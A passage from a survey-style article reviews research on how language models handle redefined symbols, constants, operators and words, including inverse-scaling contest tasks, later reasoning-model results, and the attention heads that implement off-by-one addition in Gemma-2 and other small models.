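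### The upturn in PaLM 540B

The largest PaLM model used about five times as much training compute as any model in the original contest. Wei and colleagues ran it on all 11 winning tasks. They classed six as U-shaped, meaning that accuracy fell and then rose again with scale. Only four still showed inverse scaling, and accuracy on the remaining task improved throughout. They concluded that researchers can't safely assume that a falling curve will continue in larger models.

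Memo Trap and Resisting Correction are among the six, but neither recovered fully. On Resisting Correction, PaLM 540B regained half the accuracy that the 8B model had lost relative to the 1B model. On Memo Trap, it regained about two fifths of the loss and was still below chance. The whole upturn comes from one model, and McKenzie and colleagues object to calling these curves U-shaped for the same reason. On Redefine, accuracy fell with every increase in model size.

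Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains a distractor task, which is easier than the true one. For Memo Trap, the distractor is to finish the famous quotation, for Redefine to use the ordinary meaning of the symbol, and for Resisting Correction to write the likeliest next word. The proposed sequence is:

1. Small models can do neither task and score about 50%.
2. Medium-sized models learn the distractor task, and their accuracy on the true task falls.
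3. Large models learn the true task and ignore the distractor, so accuracy rises.

They call the idea speculative and didn't test it. It fits Memo Trap, where the smallest model was near 50%, but it fits the other two tasks badly, because a model that could do neither task would not score 71.5% on Redefine or 92.6% on Resisting Correction. For those tasks, the sequence would have to start with small models getting many items right by copying or some other shortcut, and larger models would then lose this advantage as they learned the default answer better.

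The distractor explanation predicts that performance will eventually recover as models grow, but a strong prior could lead to either recovery or further decline. McKenzie and colleagues consider it plausible that models learn when to give the prompt more weight, but also possible that continued training on ordinary text strengthens the prior. GPT-4's score on Memo Trap is evidence against an automatic recovery, since GPT-4 was far more capable than the earlier models on most tests.

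#### One worked example, and room to reason

Adding one randomly chosen item and its answer to the prompt raised PaLM 540B's accuracy from 40.2% to 57.8% on Memo Trap, from 44.1% to 69.1% on Redefine and from 82.7% to 98.4% on Resisting Correction. On Redefine, accuracy had fallen as models grew, but with the example it stayed almost flat. An earlier version of Wei and colleagues' paper had reported that inverse scaling persisted on Redefine even with an example, but that result came from an error in the data the contest had released.

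More examples didn't always remove the problem in other families. The organisers gave some models up to 72 examples. Examples raised accuracy at every size for Anthropic's models on Memo Trap and DeepMind's Gopher on Redefine, but larger models still ended up doing worse. On Resisting Correction, accuracy rose with the number of examples, then fell when there were very many.

Wei and colleagues also gave PaLM one example with its reasoning written out and let it reason before answering. PaLM 540B then scored 82.5% on Memo Trap and 98.1% on Resisting Correction. On Redefine it scored 71.4%, about the same as the 1B model with no help. The worked example for Redefine was the item about the first digit of 998+109. It shows how to treat a sum as text, which may help little with a question about π or a redefined word.

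For this experiment, the researchers had to replace two-option scoring with free-form answers, which counted only if they matched exactly. The 1B model's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 0.8% on Resisting Correction and from 54.6% to 4.5% on Memo Trap. Wei and colleagues attribute such low scores to small models' limited ability to reason in steps. That may be right, but the change of scoring matters too, because a model can no longer pass by giving the altered answer a slightly higher probability than a single alternative. The experiment changed the prompt and the scoring together, so it can't show how much each contributed, but it does show that the small model's lead depended on the form of the test. When the models had to reason and produce an answer, the largest one was ahead by 97 points on Resisting Correction and 78 on Memo Trap.

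### Changes during training

If memorised text causes the decline, a single model should also get worse as it trains. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested this with Pythia, a series of open models whose developers published copies saved at regular points in training. They scored eight models, all trained on the same text and ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between 4 billion and 300 billion training tokens.

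Memo Trap gave the clearest result of the three tasks. Accuracy fell as training continued and as models got larger, and it fell faster during training in the larger models. All three effects were far too large to be due to chance. The decline during training strongly supports the memory explanation, because a model's number of parameters stays fixed while it trains and only what it has learned changes.

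Redefine showed no significant trend across the eight models, though the two largest appeared to get worse during training. On Resisting Correction, accuracy generally rose with size and training, contrary to the pattern in the contest, and only the 12B model declined late in training. Michaelov and Bergen suggest that the decline may begin at a larger model size on some tasks than on others. Their evidence comes from one series of models, so they warn that a late drop in a single model could be peculiar to that model. They also note that the four proposed causes don't neatly separate the tasks that got worse during training from those that didn't.

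The contest organisers ran a similar test on Anthropic's models at 15 points in training. On Memo Trap and Redefine, small models tended to improve throughout, while large ones improved at first and then got worse. In terms of *a* and *b*, a large model may first learn to use its prompt and later memorise the competing text so well that the prompt no longer overrides it. On Resisting Correction, most models got worse and then better, with a jump at about a billion tokens, and the largest got worse again at the end. A model that handles an altered rule well may therefore handle it less well after training on more text.

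### Reasoning models with growing budgets

A developer can also increase computation after training, by letting a model reason longer before it answers. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason longer. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on nine of the prize tasks. They gave Claude a token budget and told it to use all of it, and set the two OpenAI models to low, medium or high effort. They also tested Claude without extended reasoning, an option the OpenAI models don't offer.

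| Task | Claude Sonnet 4 | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | Lower with reasoning than without, then stable | Rose | Rose |
| Redefine | Rose | Roughly stable | Roughly stable |
| Resisting Correction | Rose | Rose | Rose |

Across the nine tasks, most trends were flat or positive. Gema and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning and more training expose different weaknesses. Longer reasoning did reduce accuracy on tasks they designed to elicit that effect. When they asked how many fruits someone has and added irrelevant mathematical statements, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. The prize tasks contain less distracting material of that kind. A reasoning model can also write down that π is now 462 before it answers.

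The exception is Claude Sonnet 4's result on Memo Trap, where its accuracy was lower with extended reasoning than without it. More reasoning did not lower accuracy further, although a steady distraction would have. The instructions also differed, because the model was told to answer directly when reasoning was off, so the wording could partly explain the drop.

These results don't show that larger models have overcome the problem, because the experiment compared each model only with itself. We also can't compare the scores with those from the contest, because the two tests presented the task differently. The contest program compared the probabilities a model gave to two continuations, without listing them in the prompt. Gema and colleagues told their models to select from the options provided and write the choice between tags. A person who sees "heavy." and "fonder." side by side under an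 instruction to end with "heavy" will notice the trick much more easily than a person finishing a proverb, and the same may be true of a model. The three models date from 2025, so the results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

### Published test items

The organisers released the data for every winning task, which let other researchers repeat the tests and use them for new purposes. Some later used Memo Trap to test decoding methods, which change how a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. But the release also put the correct answers online, where developers may collect them as training text.

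Leaked answers can't explain the upturn in PaLM 540B, because Google described that model in April 2022, before the contest opened. They are a serious concern for models trained later. Once "Absence makes the heart grow heavy" appears in enough papers and datasets, a model could pass the item by reciting the altered answer from memory, which the task was meant to rule out. A high score from a recent model is therefore weak evidence that it can set aside a learned rule, though a low score still counts against it because leaked answers should only have helped.

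New items would largely solve this problem and are easy to make. A tester can redefine π as 731 instead of 462, or ask for a different last word, and compare accuracy on the new and published versions. A model that does much better on the published ones has probably seen them. Asking for a written answer instead of offering options would also stop a model from passing merely because it ranks the default answer lower. Even then, asking for the first digit of a redefined π tests little more than whether the model can look up the new value. A calculation that uses the value is more demanding, and researchers have since set such problems with altered physical constants.

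## Redefined constants, words and operators

The strongest models now rarely fail to look up the new value of a redefined symbol. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, gave three recent models the published Redefine items. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on only 63.0%. Some items may have leaked into the models' training data and raised these scores. But when the researchers deleted the redefinition, both OpenAI models used the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so they had not simply learned to pick the odd answer. Models fail to follow redefinitions more often when they have to calculate with the new value, or when the rest of the prompt suggests the old one.

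### Constants and units of measure

In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) gave new values to 15 constants, including π, the speed of light, Avogadro's number and zero. They also changed 16 unit conversions, such as the number of seconds in a minute. Each prompt began with a line like "Redefine π as 500", followed by a question.

They redefined each constant in five ways. For π, the new values were 4.5 (close to the real one), 500 (far from it), −10 (unrealistic), the golden ratio (another constant of similar size) and Planck's constant (another constant, smaller by more than thirty orders of magnitude). They call the last two "swaps", although only one of the constants changes. The questions had three levels of difficulty:

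- look up the value: what is the first digit of π?
- do one operation: what is π multiplied by 3?
- reason in several steps: what is the Earth's surface area?

The surface area is 4πr², or about 510 million square kilometres. With π as 500, the same formula gives about 81 billion.

Stringli and colleagues tested 19 models, of which Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the newest. They asked each question on its own, with worked examples, or with an instruction to think step by step. The models either wrote an answer or chose from four options. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged whether each answer matched the altered value, the default value or neither. The researchers call an answer that matches the default value "anchored".

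The table gives results for the multi-step questions without examples or step-by-step instructions, converted from percentages to counts out of 15. The models in each family are listed from smallest to largest.

| Model | Correct with usual values | Default answer, unrealistic value | Default answer, distant swap | Default answer, distant swap, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
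| Llama 70B | 12 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Llama 405B | 11 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Mistral Large | 8 | 8 | 11 | 10 |

Stringli and colleagues report that larger models returned the memorised answer more often, but also gave more correct answers under the new values. Both numbers can rise because larger models give fewer answers that are neither memorised nor correct. The researchers nevertheless conclude that performance gets worse with scale.

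Llama 8B solved only 8 of these questions with the usual values, so it had fewer chances than the larger Llama models to return the default answer. Dividing each model's default answers after a distant swap by the number of questions it solved with the usual values gives 3/8, 5/12 and 8/11 for Llama, which still rises with model size. The Mistral ratios are 4/5, 7/10 and 11/8, with no clear trend until the last. Oddly, Mistral Large gave the default answer more often when told to change the constant than when not. Naming the constant may have helped it select the right formula, or the difference may be chance, since there were only 15 questions.

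In the Llama family, default answers to the easier questions don't show the same increase with model size. With unrealistic values and free-form answers, no Llama model gave more than one default answer out of 15 when it only had to look up the value or do one operation. After a distant swap, default answers to the one-operation questions fell from 4 in the 8B model to 1 in the 405B model.

One reason for this difference may be that most of the multi-step questions never mention the redefined constant. Someone told to redefine π as 500 and then asked for the Earth's surface area could sensibly answer 510 million square kilometres, because redefining a symbol does not change the size of the planet. Likewise, 54 grams of water contain the same number of molecules whatever value we give Avogadro's number. Most of the easier questions name the constant, which makes it much clearer that the model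 should use the new value. Larger models may therefore be better at recognising when a question is about a physical quantity, even though they score worse against the answer key. The researchers didn't test people on these questions, but relied on McKenzie and colleagues' finding that people do well on the contest's much simpler items.

The unit questions are a useful check because they do name the redefined unit. Default answers were less common there, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave none on the two hardest kinds of unit redefinition. Stringli and colleagues report the same growth with scale for units in every answer format, but their figures for free answers don't show it. On multi-step questions with unrealistic conversions, default answers fell from 5 of 16 for Mistral 7B to 2 for Mistral Large, and Llama 8B and Llama 405B each gave 4.

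The evidence that "false confidence" grows with scale is thinner still and consists only of refusals. Among answers that matched neither value, refusals made up 55.5% for Llama 8B, 38.7% for Llama 70B and 1.3% for Llama 405B. In the Mistral family, the shares were 6.6%, 18.0% and 16.3%, so the largest model had a higher share than the smallest. The researchers didn't ask the models how sure they were, and a model that refuses to treat π as −10 may be rejecting the premise rather than reporting that it can't do the sum.

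Changing the prompt helped only somewhat. On multi-step questions after a distant swap, the gap between a model's best and worst prompting style averaged 16 percentage points. Half of the models gave the fewest default answers when shown worked examples, while telling models to think step by step generally didn't help. Extended reasoning reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's default answers only slightly. Offering four answer options often made results worse, perhaps because the default answer was one of them.

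### Operators and built-in functions

*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) tests language models on Python code in which one line swaps the names of two built-in functions, for example `len`, which measures length, and `print`. After this swap, a function that should print the length of x must contain `len(print(x))`. The researchers made the test items from real code on GitHub and compared the probabilities that models gave to the corrected and original versions. Models gave higher probabilities to the familiar but now incorrect code, and larger models did worse.

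Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, tested newer models on 30 short questions about digital logic. They call it "semantic override" when a model uses the standard meaning of an operator despite a new definition in the prompt. One of their questions defines AB as A+B and asks for a simpler form of AB + A'B. In Boolean algebra, each variable is 0 or 1, "+" means OR, two letters side by side mean AND, and A' means NOT A. Under the usual rules:

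AB + A'B = (A + A')B = B

Under the altered rule, each pair of adjacent letters becomes an OR:

AB + A'B = (A + B) + (A' + B) = (A + A') + B = 1 + B = 1

The two answers differ only when B is 0. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro answered B, while Claude Haiku 4.5 applied the new definition.

In a different redefinition, the prompt described a NAND gate that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is how an AND gate behaves. Claude rejected the description and used the standard NAND table, while GPT-5.2 Pro accepted it. Thota and colleagues count Claude's answer as an error, but other questions in the same test reward models for rejecting false statements, such as an invented "reverse absorption law". A wrong description of a NAND gate could be a redefinition or a mistake, so the prompt has to make clear which it is.

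On the questions that redefine an operator or gate, Claude and GPT each scored 85.7% and Gemini scored 71.4%. These percentages fit a set of seven questions, of which Claude and GPT each answered six correctly and Gemini five. One more mistake would lower a score by 14 points, so we can't use these scores to rank the models or to estimate a reliable error rate.

Thota and colleagues also claim that all three models did worst on redefinitions, but their results by question type contradict this. Claude and Gemini did equally badly on questions with missing information, and GPT did worse on ambiguous hardware terms (83.3%). Across all three models, redefinitions do come last, but only by one answer, with 17 of 21 correct against 18 of 21 for missing information. The list of failures includes eight wrong answers from Gemini, while its overall score of 80% implies six. The test also has no matching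 questions with the operators' usual meanings, so we can't measure how much the redefinitions reduced accuracy. It does show that some capable models of early 2026 still failed on a redefinition question that takes two lines of algebra to solve.

### Words followed by ordinary text

A redefined word usually has to keep its new meaning over several sentences. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) tested how easily later text undoes that new meaning. They ran all 870 ordered pairs of 30 common words through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model.

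In one of the 870 pairs, the prompt tells the model to interpret the word "letter" as if it were "mouse", and the model then continues "The cat chased the tiny gray". On average across all pairs, the redefinition raised the probability of the substitute (here "letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the natural word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%. Some of this rise may come from merely mentioning the word in the prompt, because both words also became more likely in sentences where the redefinition gave no reason to use the substitute.

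The researchers then put one more sentence between the redefinition and the text to complete, without hinting that the sentence was related to the redefinition. The table adapts their example.

| Inserted sentence | How it uses the words | Effect on the redefinition |
|---|---|---|
| The letter eats crumbs. | "letter" for a mouse, as instructed | Almost none |
| The mouse eats crumbs. | "mouse" in its usual sense | Reversed: the model prefers "mouse" again |
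| She posted the mouse. | "mouse" for a letter, the opposite substitution | Reversed |
| The letter came on Monday. | "letter" in its usual sense | Weakened but not reversed |

The inserted sentences changed the probabilities very little without a redefinition, so they mattered mainly as evidence about whether the new meaning still applied. Repetition could explain why "mouse" becomes more likely after a sentence that contains it, but not why "letter" becomes less likely after a sentence that repeats it, as in the last row.

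It's less clear that the model did anything wrong. The prompt defines how to interpret "letter", but the test measures which word the model writes. A person who had agreed to read "letter" as "mouse" might still call a mouse a mouse, particularly after seeing someone else do so. Goworek and Dubossarsky also tried four other wordings on 56 of the pairs, including an instruction to change only how the model interpreted the words, not how it used them. The general pattern stayed the same, which suggests that the shift in word choice isn't purely a result of following instructions. The study covers one fairly small model and measures only its output, so it doesn't show how the model internally links a word to its new meaning.

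### Definitions in translation and contracts

Translation tests interpretation more directly, because the model has to put the new meaning into another language. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) gave new English meanings to 150 Mandarin nouns and asked nine models to translate sentences containing them. In one prompt, the word for "programmer" means "apple". The models used the supplied meaning in 75% of translations and the familiar one in 19%. The rest contained both meanings or neither.

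Here too, the surrounding sentence affected which meaning models used. They used the supplied meaning 86% of the time when it suited the sentence (an apple that is ripe) and 64% when the familiar meaning suited it better (a programmer with a job). In a second experiment, both meanings fitted the sentence, such as one animal in place of another. Models still chose the supplied meaning 80% of the time, so they were not using it only to repair sentences that would otherwise make no sense.

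The way the prompt introduced the definition made a similar difference:

| Introduction to the definition | Translations with the supplied meaning (%) |
|---|---|
| Ignore any newly created rule | 59.7 |
| This is a language game | 71.7 |
| This is a newly documented variety of Mandarin | 77.5 |
| A bare dictionary entry | 82.0 |
| Use it even if it conflicts with standard Mandarin | 84.5 |

In the first row, seven of the nine models used the new meaning more often than not, even though the prompt told them to ignore it. A model that adopted every definition it saw, regardless of its instructions, would still score perfectly on Redefine.

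Reasoning before answering fixed this in GPT-5.5 but made it worse in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. GPT-5.5 used the unwanted meaning in 29% of translations without reasoning and in none with reasoning, and it still followed the definition almost every time under the other introductions. With reasoning, the two Qwen3 models used the supplied meaning in about 99% of all translations, including those where they should have ignored it.

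In all four families with two model sizes, the larger model used the supplied meaning more often, the opposite of what Stringli and colleagues report for constants. Differences between the tasks could explain this, since the redefined noun appears in the sentence the model has to translate, and the model only needs to replace it, without recalling a formula.

Real documents also redefine words, usually less drastically. Wu and Xiao describe a contract in which "Trademarks" covers only the names on an attached list. A later clause requires a distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks, and the question is whether that duty covers a similar name that isn't on the list. GPT-5.6 Terra answered correctly only when it was given the definition.

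The main experiments compare answers with and without the definition to distinguish a model that lacks a rule from one that fails to apply it. On questions about invented business vocabularies, giving DeepSeek V4 Flash the original definition raised its accuracy from 70% to 97%. Asking it to first explain the term from its own knowledge raised accuracy only to 71%, fixing 86 errors but causing 79 new ones. Errors made without the definition can also be hard to detect by asking again. On 41% of the questions DeepSeek got wrong without it, the model repeated the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts.

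In real contracts, the definition fixed only about half of the errors. Some of the remaining errors may be faults in the answer key, which a language model drafted. Two other models checked 20 of the contract questions, and both agreed with the key on only 13, compared with 18 of 20 for the invented vocabularies.

DeepSeek scored 97% with these business definitions, while a slightly later version scored 63% on Redefine. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the business definitions were ones a company might use, and many Redefine items are deliberately absurd. Models may follow a plausible redefinition more readily than an arbitrary one.

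### Which redefinitions hold

The wording of a redefinition and how later text uses the term are the best-supported predictors of whether a model follows it, because researchers varied them while keeping the redefinition itself the same. Wu, Court and Elsner found that changing "means" to "may mean" lowered the use of supplied meanings from 75% to 57%, and the rate fell in every model. Repeating the definition up to five times in one place didn't reliably help, but putting one copy before the task and another after the sentence raised the rate to 87%. Models therefore follow a redefinition more often when the prompt states it firmly, places it close to where they need it and contains no later text that uses the old meaning.

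A stronger prior makes a model less likely to adopt a new meaning, but the measured effect is modest. Models adopted new meanings for 71% of the most common Mandarin nouns and 79% of the least common. Word frequency is only a rough stand-in for the strength of a model's prior, which the researchers didn't measure directly. They also cite an earlier test, WinoDict, in which PaLM 540B did worse with new definitions of familiar words than with definitions of made-up ones.

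The number of steps is the least certain of the four. The constants test suggests that redefinitions fail more often in longer calculations, but its longer questions also tend to leave out the name of the constant. Asking for the Earth's surface area "using the redefined value of π" would separate the two effects. The logic example shows that even a short derivation can go wrong when it uses a redefined operator that a model normally applies automatically.

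The choice of model matters more than any of these features. On the same translation prompts, DeepSeek-LLM-7B used the supplied meaning 25% of the time, while Gemma-3-27B used it 98% of the time.

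## Off-by-one addition and the function-induction heads

The tests of redefined symbols measured only models' answers. Ye and colleagues chose an altered rule simple enough to trace through a model one attention head at a time. In their task, off-by-one addition, every answer is one more than the true sum. They found that a small set of heads carries this "+1" from the worked examples to the new question.

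### The task and the six models

A prompt for off-by-one addition lists worked sums such as 4+3=8, 3+2=6 and 6+0=7, then gives a new sum to complete. The two numbers in a sum usually differ, so the examples rule out the alternative "double the first number and add one".

The researchers wrote 100 test questions with numbers from 0 to 999, each with up to 32 worked examples. They made sure that no example had the same answer as its test question. Without this control, a model could get 7 for 3+3 by copying a 7 from an earlier example. Two of the models, Mistral 7B and Gemma-2 9B, scored higher when the answer was among the examples, so they seem to copy when they can.

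The other four models were Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Qwen-2.5 7B and Phi-4 14B. All six learned the rule to some extent, and more examples always raised their accuracy. Llama-3 and Phi-4 were almost perfect with eight examples. In a demonstration for their conference talk, Ye and colleagues show Llama-3 completing "2+2=" with 5 after a single example, 1+1=3. Gemma-2 needed more examples. On numbers from 0 to 9, its accuracy was 33% with four examples and 86% with sixteen.

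A few examples can therefore be enough to override a very strong prior, even in fairly small models. Gemma-2 and Llama-3 generally did worse with larger offsets, but Gemma-2 handled +10 and −10 well, perhaps because it splits numbers into digits and these offsets don't change the units digit.

### Three groups of heads in Gemma-2

Most of the tracing took place in Gemma-2 9B, with numbers from 0 to 9 and four examples in each prompt. Researchers label a head by its layer and its position within that layer, counting both from 0, so H39.7 is head 7 in layer 39. The model's last layer is layer 41.

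Ye and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the answer. They first looked for heads that act directly on the logits, and found that ten of the 672 heads had an effect *r* with a magnitude above 2%. Four of these are in the last two layers and attend almost entirely to the current token and the start-of-text marker. The other six attend from the final "=" to the answers in the worked examples. The strongest of the six, H39.7, had an *r* of −27%.

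The researchers then traced what each of those six heads copies from the examples' answers. This led them to eight more heads, which attend from an example's answer to the "=" just before it. Further patching revealed no other heads with a large effect.

| Group | Heads | Layers | Where they attend | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 8 | 29–38 | From an example's answer to the "=" before it | Register the gap between the expected and the shown answer |
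| Function-induction heads | 6 | 25–39 | From the final "=" to the examples' answers | Carry "+1" to the test question |
| Consolidation heads | 4 | 40–41 | To the current token and the start of the text | Settle between 6 and 7 |

For the prompt "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", Ye and colleagues propose this sequence:

1. At the "=" of "1+1=", early layers work out 2 and prepare to predict it.
2. The next token turns out to be 3. At its position, the previous-token heads attend back to the "=" and bring in information about the expected 2, so the residual stream there can register the mismatch.
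3. At the final "=", early layers work out 6. The function-induction heads attend to the examples' answers, pick up the mismatch and add "+1" to the stream.
4. The last layers apply "+1" to 6, and the consolidation heads weigh 6 against 7.

The arrangement resembles the pair of heads that copies a repeated pattern, but a function-induction head retrieves a relation between two numbers instead of the token that an ordinary induction head retrieves and repeats. The model can then apply that relation to a number that does not appear in the prompt.

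If the model computes the ordinary sum and then corrects it, the altered rule should affect the answer only in the later layers. Results from the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after each layer into logits as if no layers remained, fit this prediction. The scores for 6 and 7 followed similar curves on the standard and altered prompts until about layer 25. On the altered prompt, the lead of 6 over 7 then fell sharply after layer 38, where H39.7 and H39.12 add their output.

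H25.13 fits this account less well. It is classified as a function-induction head, but it is in an earlier layer than every previous-token head on the list, so it must get its share of "+1" from somewhere else.

Step 2 is also hard to confirm, because the standard and altered prompts are identical up to the first "=". The model's prediction of 2 is therefore the same in both runs, and patching it from one into the other changes nothing. The previous-token heads must differ between the runs for another reason. They may respond to the unexpected 3, or the model may already predict a higher sum by the second or third example.

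Ablating these heads almost completely restored ordinary addition on both off-by-one and off-by-two prompts, which shows that the heads matter. But when the researchers added the heads' output to an unrelated prompt, it promoted the number below the usual answer as well as the number above it. They attribute this to the change of prompt and to averaging over several positions.

The role of the consolidation heads is the least certain. In a similar test, their combined output favoured the usual answer over the altered one, so it worked against the function-induction heads. Ye and colleagues say they don't know exactly what these heads do or why they emerge.

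### Removing the function-induction heads

The researchers tested whether the six function-induction heads were necessary by giving Gemma-2 sixteen examples of off-by-one addition and replacing the heads' outputs with those from the matching prompt for standard addition. Accuracy fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six randomly chosen heads made little difference.

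These heads help promote the ordinary answer on standard prompts, so the replacement values might have pushed the model towards 6 as well as removing the altered rule. Setting the heads' outputs to zero avoids this problem and gave the same result, 0% on off-by-one addition and 100% on ordinary addition.

Without these heads, Gemma-2 goes back to giving the ordinary sum, 6, so the rest of the model can still compute it. If Gemma-2 had produced 7 by an entirely separate procedure, removing part of that procedure would probably have caused a variety of mistakes, at least some of the time. Together with the timing, this makes off-by-one addition a good candidate for a task where the model corrects the ordinary answer rather than computing a new one from scratch.

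### How single heads supply parts of "+1"

The ablation doesn't show whether the heads carry "+1" or the finished answer, 7. To find out, Ye and colleagues took each head's output from off-by-one prompts and added it to the residual stream at the last "=" of a prompt without addition, such as "2=2, 3=", which the model would normally continue with 3. A head that carried the answer 7 would make 7 more likely regardless of the number before the last "=", while one that carried "+1" would make 4 more likely after "3=" and 6 more likely after "5=".

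They repeated this for every number *x* from 0 to 9 and recorded how the logits of all ten digits changed. They also included three heads that had narrowly missed the 2% threshold. Together, the nine heads promoted *x*+1, but their individual effects were quite different:

| Head | Main effect in off-by-one addition |
|---|---|
| H39.7 | Promotes *x*+1 |
| H32.1 | Promotes digits greater than *x* |
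| H24.9 | Suppresses *x* |
| H28.6 | Suppresses *x*−1 |
| H25.13 | Suppresses *x* |

A head that only suppresses *x* doesn't determine which digit should replace it, and a head that promotes every digit above 3 doesn't distinguish 4 from 8. The heads' effects overlap at *x*+1, so their sum singles out that digit.

The researchers then repeated the test with head outputs from prompts that demonstrated other offsets (−2, −1 and +2). H24.9 suppressed *x* at every offset. The effects of H39.7, H39.12 and H25.13 changed with the offset, and H25.13's effect was strongest at +2 and −2. Some heads therefore mainly push the model away from the usual answer, while others carry information about what should replace it.

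These outputs came from other prompts, so they contained no information about the new *x*. Later layers must have combined them with *x*. H39.7 is so near the end of the model that only layer 39's MLP and the last two layers could have done this for its output.

The heads are also active in ordinary addition. Their combined outputs on standard prompts promoted *x* and suppressed *x*−1. Ye and colleagues suggest that the heads may sharpen or check the ordinary answer. Another possibility is that they always transmit the offset shown in the examples, which is zero for ordinary sums.

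### Transfer to other tasks and models

If the heads carry an offset, they should also help with other tasks that shift an answer by a fixed amount. Ye and colleagues tried several such tasks in Gemma-2:

- Off-by-two addition, where 3+3 is 8.
- Shifted multiple choice, where the model answers a question from the MMLU exam collection but has to give the next letter, such as C when the correct option is B.
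- A Caesar cipher, where each letter stands for one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of two, "c" becomes "e".

In each case, replacing the six heads sharply reduced accuracy on the altered task, and the model gave more answers that followed the default rule. But the six heads didn't account for all of the accuracy, which was still 12% on shifted questions about government and politics and 36% on the cipher with a shift of two. Replacing the three weaker heads as well brought both figures close to 0%, so those three may matter more for letters than for numbers.

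The researchers had to choose tasks that Gemma-2 could do. They took multiple-choice questions from six subjects in which it scored about 90% under the normal rule. On the cipher, it did reasonably well only with shifts of −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 13. The function-induction heads were involved wherever it could do the altered task, but this finding doesn't cover most possible shifts.

Researchers have also found models reusing parts in other tasks. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. It converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts the result to February. The model appears to use the same internal addition module for several tasks with a similar structure. This module does ordinary addition, whereas the heads that Gemma-2 reuses modify an answer.

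Ye and colleagues repeated the search in three other models and found all three groups of heads, although the consolidation heads in Mistral were weaker and less consistent.

| Model | Number of layers | Function-induction heads | Layers where they occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 42 | 6 | 25–39 |
| Llama-3 8B | 32 | 3 | 23–26 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 7 | 30–31 |
| Llama-2 7B | 32 | 6 | 29–31 |

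Removing the function-induction heads made all four of these models return to ordinary addition. The evidence is weakest for Llama-2, which got only 6% of off-by-one sums right with numbers from 0 to 9. The combined effect of its heads was closer to "+2" than "+1". The models are small by current standards, so the results don't show whether much larger models use the same mechanism.

Training a transformer on both kinds of sum isn't enough to produce this ability. The researchers trained a three-layer model on equal numbers of prompts demonstrating ordinary and off-by-one addition. It scored 54% on ordinary addition and 42% on off-by-one, roughly what it would get by choosing between the rules at random, regardless of the examples. When they trained it on offsets of 0 and 2, it scored 76% on an offset of 1, which was not in its training data, and no more than 16% on either offset it was trained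 on. It seems to have averaged the two rules instead of inferring the right one from the prompt.

### Function-vector heads

Researchers had already found heads that carry a demonstrated task to a new question. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, identified them as follows:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, such as naming a country's capital, and average each head's output at the last token.
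2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Repeat for every head and many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average effect.

The function vector for a task *t* is the sum of the average outputs of the selected heads:

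v(t) = Σ ā(h, t), summed over the selected heads h

Here ā(h, t) is the average output of head *h* on prompts for task *t*. When researchers add v(t) to the residual stream of a prompt without examples, the model tends to perform the task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson independently discovered the same kind of vector in 2023.

Like function-induction heads, function-vector heads mostly attend to the answers in the examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt tracked function-vector heads and ordinary induction heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but the researchers saw no change in the opposite direction. Ye and colleagues suggest checking whether function-induction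 heads develop in the same way.

The off-by-one addition study describes function-induction heads as a special case of function-vector heads, used when a task has a second step. In Llama-2 7B, the ten strongest function-vector heads from Todd and colleagues' study are in layers 9 to 16, while the function-induction heads are in layers 29 to 31. This difference fits the tasks, since a model can recall a capital as soon as it has identified the country but can't add one to a sum until it has worked out the sum.

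This explanation is plausible, but the lack of overlap is only weak evidence for it, because the two sets came from different tasks and different search methods. Applying Todd and colleagues' method to off-by-one prompts would give a fairer comparison.

### Adding *k* without a sum first

Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, studied a simpler task that helps to test the explanation. In this task, add-*k*, a model sees a prompt such as "5→8, 1→4, 2→" and has to infer that it should add 3. The study used values of *k* from 1 to 30. Add-*k* requires an inference similar to the one in off-by-one addition, but the model doesn't need to work out a sum before adding *k*. It also isn't a counterfactual variant, because the arrow has no usual arithmetic meaning that the examples contradict. Llama-3-8B-instruct got 87% of the questions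 right with five examples.

#### Finding the heads

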